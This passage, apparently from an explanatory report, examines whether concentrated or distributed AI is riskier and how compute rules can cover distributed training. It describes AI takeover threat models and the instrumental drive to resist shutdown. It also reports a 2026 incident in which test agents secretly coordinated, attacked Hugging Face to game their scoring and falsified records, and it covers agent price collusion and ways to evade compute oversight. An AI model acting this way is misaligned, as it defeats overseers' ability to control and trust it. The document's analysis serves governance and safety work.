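| A company rents out its model from one data center to a million customers | Concentrated | Concentrated | Distributed | Distributed |
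| A government runs its own model at fifty sites | Distributed | Concentrated | Concentrated | Concentrated |
| Volunteers train a model together, and each uses a copy | Distributed | Distributed | Distributed | Distributed |
| Agents with different users secretly pursue a common goal | Either | Either | Distributed on paper | Concentrated |

According to the post, the fear that AI will seize power assumes concentrated control, with all the powerful systems acting as a single agent. If millions of people give AI systems different tasks, and retrain some to suit their own preferences, one harmful agent is much less likely to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

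But different instructions don't guarantee different goals. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe an agent that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to run right instead of to get the coin, and during training both goals led to the same behavior. If a million customers rent copies of a model with a hidden flaw like this, every copy has it, whatever the customers ask for. Concentrated development can therefore lead to shared goals even when control looks distributed.

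### Why one system could be worse

A powerful agent could be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless. Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same few subgoals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists them as staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible has reason to acquire more computers and to prevent people from switching it off. An agent with no rivals of similar strength has much less reason to compromise than one that may have to bargain with such rivals.

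Speed makes mistakes harder to correct. If a system thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, it can do 38 years' worth of human thinking in the two weeks a government takes to decide to shut it down. Another system of the same speed might react in time, but there won't be one if all the fast hardware runs a single agent. Speed is less of an advantage for plans that involve building factories or shipping goods.

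Concentration can also be dangerous when the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, which left those people some influence, and eventually collapsed if they didn't meet basic human needs. A ruler whose clerks, police and soldiers are all obedient machines would depend on far fewer people. Making AI more obedient doesn't reduce this danger, and may increase it.

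### How much hardware would it take?

Most discussions of concentration assume that only a few companies and governments can afford the hardware for the most powerful AI. Some researchers think this is true only of language models. They expect somebody to discover a learning algorithm that is closer to the human brain's and needs far less computation. On one estimate, a single gaming GPU could train a system with human-level ability and run it at human speed.

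This estimate is based on the human brain, whose basic design fits into a fairly small genome. People have invented farming, computers and rockets without further changes to that design. So there must be a learning algorithm that can do all this, and it may be fairly simple. Once an early version did something impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, compared with millions in some forecasts based on language models. The change could take two years at most, or happen within a single training run.

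If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such a system. The first one could then copy itself onto other people's chips, which might be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies. These copies would run on distributed hardware but pursue the same goal. Governments that monitor only large data centers would probably miss the start of this.

Critics accept that better algorithms may exist but doubt that one would arrive so suddenly. They argue that early versions would be inefficient, so researchers would first get useful results on large clusters. One critic expects somebody to automate much of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Programs for the board game Go are a partial precedent. The same critic estimates that going from skilled human level to far beyond the best players took 30 to 300 times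 as much computation, and earlier programs had spent years in the human range.

Critics also argue that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful before the next appeared, and researchers who copied the parts would see gradual progress. But researchers might copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. The steam engine developed through a series of simpler machines, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

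Nobody has found such an algorithm, and the one-GPU figure depends largely on contested views about what the brain computes. The argument does show that a concentrated system need not be large. A tightly connected system on one desk could have a single goal and no effective rivals, while a huge data center may serve competing customers.

### Safe agents, unsafe groups

Developers mostly test one model at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that this could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. General ability might first appear in a network of agents that each have only some of the necessary skills. Tomašev and colleagues call such a network a patchwork AGI. By passing each task to whichever agent had the right skills or tools, the network could do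 things that no single agent could.

The economic argument for this is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks. A company sorting a million invoices will choose a cheap specialized agent if it is good enough. As more companies do this, they create a market of specialists that can hire each other. The network could become generally capable gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, and there might be no clear moment when AGI arrived. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data.

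It would also be hard to say who is responsible for what the network does. If 40 agents from 12 companies each contribute a small step to a fraud, every company may be able to show that its own agents did nothing unusual.

There is mixed evidence that such a network would outperform its best member. In the earlier experiments with divided data, groups of agents became less accurate as they grew. Single models have also become much better at long tasks since 2025, so a patchwork may have less of a head start over them than the paper assumes. But these points concern when such a network might appear, and one made of very capable agents would be harder to oversee than one made of weak agents.

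Pierucci and colleagues look at what can go wrong when every agent does its job. They cite experiments in which AI agents in simulated markets divided products among themselves or competed less, although nobody had told them to.

For example, two companies sell the same product, and each lets an agent decide how much to make. The price in dollars is 130 minus the total number of units sold per day, and each unit costs $10 to make. If each agent picks the best response to the other's output, both make 40 units, the price is $50 and each company earns $1,600 a day. If both cut output to 30, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. One agent could then earn $2,025 for a day by making 45 units, but the other would probably respond by making more too, and both would end up back at $1,600. Agents that compete every day can learn to keep output low without communicating.

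Both agents have done what their owners asked, which was to earn as much as possible. Testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong, because the harm to customers comes from how the two respond to each other. Price-fixing is a familiar harm, however, and it hasn't led to catastrophe when people have done it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether groups of agents would try to take power.

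Both papers propose governing the system as a whole. Pierucci and colleagues want a public set of rules that defines what each agent may do, what others can observe, what penalties follow and how evidence is kept. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defense: well-designed markets, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The markets would be separated from the open internet, and people would check important outputs before they took effect. If each layer independently missed 10% of dangerous events, one in 10,000 would get past all four. But monitors that are copies of the agents would probably share their blind spots.

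### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to listen to their citizens. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to serve people. This danger exists even if every AI system does what its owner asks, with no collusion and no agent seeking power.

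Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income. Suppose AI triples the size of the economy but the workers' share falls to 10%. For every $100 the economy produced before, it now produces $300, but workers get $30 instead of $60. If the economy grows tenfold instead, they get $100, so they are richer but control a much smaller share of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this second case relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people struggle to afford necessities when AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

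People could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, or by owning shares in them. But according to the paper, the systems influence each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape laws and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' support less. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong these effects are. Many countries with highly unequal wealth still have elections and welfare programs, though all of them still depend on most of their workers.

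Distribution makes this problem harder in one respect. Suppose ten shipping companies compete, and human review of every major decision adds 5% to their costs. If one company drops the review, it can undercut the others until they drop it too. All ten might prefer that everyone keep the review, but none can bring that about alone. A single company without competitors could keep it, and a government could make it compulsory for everyone, though neither would necessarily choose to.

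### Would separate services be safer?

Drexler proposes avoiding the danger of a single powerful agent by not building one. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task within a set time and budget. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation program's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, however intelligent it becomes. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown would not help it do that, and developers who train it to be efficient would also train it not to waste effort on such things. The whole collection of programs may still grow and absorb resources, as an economy does, but he sees no more reason to attribute a will to it than to an ecosystem.

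Services could still work together against their users. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent this among systems that answer questions. Several different systems can propose answers while others look for faults, and a single honest critic can expose a deception. Copies of one critic would add little, just as copies add little to a vote, and Drexler recommends systems with different training, information and roles.

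One objection is that customers want more than bounded services. Somebody who wants to get rich without effort will pay for an agent with the open-ended task of pursuing any opportunity with little supervision. The agents that wrote a C compiler over two weeks already had a much broader task than translating a sentence. Another objection is that an orchestrator can combine bounded services into a long plan that none of them represents. The plan as a whole can be harmful and run too long even if each step is harmless and finishes on time.

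Drexler recognizes some of these risks, noting that AI services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also says researchers need to study how to prevent collections of services from behaving like agents. His proposal is therefore better read as a way to design AI than as a forecast that AI will be safe. It also depends on companies keeping their systems different, even though running thousands of copies of one model is often cheaper.

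### What holds human groups back

Some of what has limited dangerous, powerful groups of people may not limit AI. A large conspiracy is slow because its members have to meet, persuade each other and pass orders down. Some members object, leave for a better offer or talk to a journalist. The more people a plan requires, the more likely one of them will stop or expose it.

Copies of a model could avoid most of these delays, since they communicate quickly and may need few managers. Copies also start with the same dispositions. If one accepts a plan, others in the same situation probably will too, so dissent is a weaker safeguard. They lack some common reasons for betraying a group, such as protecting a family or career.

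Still, copies don't cooperate perfectly. They see different information and can reach different decisions, and some models in the earlier experiments withheld useful facts from their own team. Copies are also easier to monitor and stop than human conspirators, because a developer can record every message and every step of their written reasoning, rerun them under different conditions and stop them all at once. How much this helps depends on whether somebody reads the records in time.

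### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

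Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They began to look together for a general way to get a passing score, and METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked. Together the agents achieved things that none could have done alone, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task but gave the others useful information.

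The group had leaders, but no single agent commanded it. One agent coordinated much of the work, yet METR estimates that this agent sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. At least one agent recognized the plan as malicious and refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest.

The incident looks like strong evidence for those who fear distributed systems. Agents formed a group that nobody had designed, took on an aim that no user had given them, and did more together than they could have done separately. Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown what 700 could do together. The incident also weakens the argument that agents coordinate too badly to be dangerous as a group, although they did duplicate a lot of work.

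In most other respects, however, this was a concentrated system. One company, OpenAI, developed the models, launched the agents and controlled the infrastructure they shared. The agents ran on several models, but they had similar tasks and the same kind of reason to cheat. OpenAI could in principle have stopped all of them, which nobody could do with agents that belonged to a hundred companies. The incident shows that ownership by one company doesn't guarantee control, but it doesn't show whether agents with different owners would have worked together in the same way.

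It is also a partial test of Drexler's views on collusion. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier, and most of them were present.

| Condition that helps collusion (Drexler) | Was it present in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 1,200 agents communicated |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Yes |
| Participants are similar | Largely, with several models but similar tasks |
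| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Largely, since agents read each other's messages for days |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Partly |

The large number of agents did not protect Hugging Face, because the attack could succeed without most of them. Having many agents helps when any one of them can stop the plan, as an honest critic can by exposing a false answer. Drexler could fairly reply that nobody had arranged these agents as he recommends. But he assumes that developers can control what information each system receives, and OpenAI had tried and failed to keep its agents apart.

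The investigation also shows that machines are much easier to study than human conspirators, but still hard to study. The investigators obtained the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

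### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about whether safe systems can contain a dangerous one. Suppose the world can have either one AI project or ten equally powerful ones, and each project has a 10% chance of producing a system that tries to cause a disaster.

| | One project | Ten projects that fail independently | Ten projects that share the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad system is enough for a disaster | 10% | 65% | 10% |
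| A disaster requires at least six of the ten to be bad | 10% | 0.015% | 10% |

If one bad system can cause a catastrophe that the others can't stop, for example by releasing a pathogen, ten independent projects are much more dangerous than one. If the other systems can defend against it, ten projects are much safer than one. People who favor concentration tend to think that attack is easier than defense, and those who favor distribution tend to think the opposite. The answer may differ between areas, since defenders can repair software within hours but need much longer to produce and distribute a vaccine.

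The right-hand column shows a separate disagreement about how similar the systems will be. Ten companies that use the same training methods and similar data may make the same mistakes, and ten that license one model almost certainly will. Spreading ownership across companies then provides little protection against bad goals, though it can still prevent one person from commanding all the systems. People who think training methods reliably produce the intended goals worry less about shared flaws and more about who gives the orders.

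The sides also disagree about who could stop a dangerous development. A single developer can pause without falling behind a rival, but others may have no way to make it pause. Twenty competing developers can expose each other's failures, but each has a reason to continue while the others do. Binding rules could in theory combine the advantages of both by keeping many developers but making them all stop at the same point. To enforce such rules, a regulator has to know who is training powerful systems, which is much harder if training needs little hardware or can be spread over many sites.

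## Can rules on large data centers cover training spread over many sites?

Rules on large data centers can cover a training run spread over a dozen big sites, because each site is still too large to hide. They would probably miss a run spread over many small sites, unless governments also tracked who owns the chips. No known run over small sites has come close in size to the largest centralized runs, and researchers disagree about how much that will change.

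### Why regulators look at computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that computing power is much easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect the training. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop someone from getting them. Computation is also easy to measure and report, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

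The amount of computation used to train a model also gives a rough idea of what it might be able to do before anyone has tested it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), by Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND and his co-authors, describes thresholds based on this amount as imperfect, but among the best options available for picking out models that need closer scrutiny.

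### Total computation or hardware in one place

Some rules apply to the total computation in a training run. As the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law. One way to estimate the total, according to the European Commission, is

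total computation = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × share of that speed used

The location of the chips makes no difference to the result.

Other rules apply to connected hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, and the draft rule for carrying it out. Both covered clusters with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

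Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 150,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company runs them at 40% of that speed.

| | One site | Ten sites with slow links |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Total training computation | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Above 10²⁵ operations in total? | Yes | Yes |
| Peak operations per second at each site | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
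| Above 10²⁰ operations per second? | Yes | No |

Spreading the run out can even raise the total computation. If the ten sites waste a third of their computation because their copies of the model drift apart, the company needs 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations to get an equally good model.

But the authorities rely on the developer to report the total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. A company that sells its model openly in Europe has good reason to comply, since it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer who trains a model in secret won't report anything, so the authorities have to find the hardware.

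In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting up a training run to avoid oversight, much as criminals split bank deposits to stay below reporting limits. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objects that evaders can tell from a per-facility limit exactly how small to make the pieces.

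### Big sites and small sites

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is hard to find five gigawatts of power in one place, which gives large companies a practical reason to use several sites. But in the 10-gigawatt run that Epoch AI outlined, the dozen sites would still average about 800 megawatts each. Power use and satellite images would reveal sites of that size, and a regulator could add them up.

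Small sites are much harder to spot, but their owners would need to combine many chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest active network for training over the internet had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a frontier data center. It thought such networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but doubted that they would reach the frontier this decade.

That is less reassuring for regulators than it sounds, because the frontier keeps moving while a legal threshold stays fixed. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run described earlier, reached about a twentieth of the European threshold. If internet runs keep growing 20-fold a year, one could pass that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B. Authorities could find these projects because they recruit contributors publicly, but might find it hard to decide which of hundreds of contributors is responsible for the model.

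Rahman, who works at MIRI, considers a developer with plenty of money who wants to stay hidden. He built a simulator based on published experiments and assumed ordinary internet connections, up to two years of training and no more computing power at any site than 16 H100s provide. These are his estimates for passing three thresholds:

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Hardware cost | Central training that would give an equally good model |
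|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 10²⁵ operations, training over small sites costs about three times as much as training in one place, which a determined developer might accept. Going from there to 10²⁶ multiplies the cost by more than 100, but improves the model only as much as roughly tripling the computation at a single site would. This is partly because averaging the work of so many separate copies of the model wastes much of it, and partly because small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a model that is too small for the amount of computation.

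Rahman's estimates support his claim that a hidden run could pass the legal thresholds, but not his broader conclusion that spread-out training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. By his adjusted measure, even the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to only about the amount of computation that is thought to have gone into GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Better training methods would help, but developers who train centrally can use most of them too.

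The simulator also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Rahman based its main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then applied them to as many as 250 times that number. He also assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on. Some of his other assumptions were too cautious. He originally assumed that sites could compress their updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B compressed them 146-fold with little loss of quality.

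The main reason to expect hidden training to become easier is that distributed training needs less and less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, authorities could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a secret network is very likely to be found, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and some technicians would talk. But Rahman later estimated that a run could pass 10²⁵ operations with only dozens of sites, which a small and loyal team could perhaps manage. MIRI also has a stake in the answer, since it wants governments to adopt its treaty.

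### Computation used after training

A training threshold can fail even if every developer reports honestly. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that it works only if models trained below it are not dangerous. Many copies of a modest model may be able to do things one copy can't, as when agents make hundreds of attempts at a problem and keep the one that passes a test.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, this takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. A customer then runs 10,000 copies for a year, each generating 50 tokens per second. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the copies use another 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is more than 10²⁵, but the operations used to run the copies don't count toward the threshold.

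The European total covers only computation that improves the model before its release. It includes the computation used to generate private training examples, even those the developer throws away. It excludes computation used to answer customers or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learns.

The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power helps when a single copy is already very capable, but it is harder to apply when the capability comes from how a customer organizes thousands of copies, since the developer may never have tested that arrangement.

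The European threshold is also under pressure because many more models now reach it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had called for an update. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, fewer ordinary developers would have extra duties, but customers could run unlimited copies of much stronger models that had received no extra scrutiny.

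In Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting the computation used to train and run AI systems. His example caps training at 10²⁷ operations and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. To measure speed, he would count every computation that could have affected an answer. Ten thousand copies of a model would therefore count together if they exchange messages, but separately if they work for different customers.

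This matches the distinction between separate workers and a coordinated group, but it would be hard to apply. Someone would have to record which agents influenced each other, often across several companies. The example cap is also so high that a customer could coordinate ten million copies without exceeding it, since the 10,000 copies above together run at about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

### Counting, tracking and reporting

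Governments can write rules based on the total hardware across sites. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule about data centers that rent computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to such a data center if it will provide those companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

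According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit also applies to linked data centers that share resources or balance their workloads. Ten linked sites that each provide 100 H100s would therefore exceed it, although no single site would. The rule is meant to restrict access to chips, not to supervise training, but a training rule could count linked sites together in the same way.

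Adding up sites takes a lot of paperwork. Suppliers have to find out who a data center's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data center's operator refuses to say, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk welcomes the rule but says its success will depend on enforcement.

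A regulator could also lower the size at which a site must register, but then it would have far more sites to watch. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. That is enough for 52 sites with 300,000 chips each, about the size of the largest data centers at the time, or for nearly a million sites with 16 chips each.

MIRI's treaty would require registration above 16 H100s, which cost about $400,000. MIRI has since added a limit on memory. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for an equally good model. He rates the main countermeasures as follows:

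| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Registering chips and verifying their location | High | Medium | Low |
| Limiting memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspecting sites at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
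| Rewarding whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. *The Closing Window* is less dismissive of traffic monitoring and suggests internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but says skilled evaders might avoid detection. Monitoring would also expose the traffic of many people who have nothing to do with AI. Kryś and colleagues add that cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, because each company sees only its own part of a training run.

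A chip registry doesn't require monitoring internet traffic, and it becomes more useful when spread-out training is inefficient, because the run then needs more chips. Large purchases are easier to detect with it than small ones. At $25,000 per H100, the world's stock is worth about $390 billion. A $3.8 billion purchase is about 1% of that and hard to conceal, while a $31 million purchase is less than 0.01%.

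Chips that report their location would make a registry harder to cheat. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed a bill in 2026 to require this for exported chips, and that senators added a version to their defense bill. But many chips already in use can't be upgraded to report their location. A registry would also miss a gaming GPU, which is enough to train a powerful system in the scenario discussed earlier.

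Owners may object that registration reveals trade secrets, and chips that report what they are computing would reveal even more. MIRI's *Summary* describes automated reviews that would keep this information private and involve people only when necessary. The most skeptical position, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Mueller, is that AI training is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling all distributed computing. This is a good argument against trying to catch every small training run, but a weaker one against tracking billion-dollar purchases of specialized chips.

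Governments can also put duties on developers and protect employees who report violations. The US program for reporting securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and Rahman suggests something similar for unauthorized training. Such a program needs no new hardware, and it works better when a training run has many sites, because more people know about the run. It works much less well when the developer is a foreign government whose employees can't safely contact anyone abroad.
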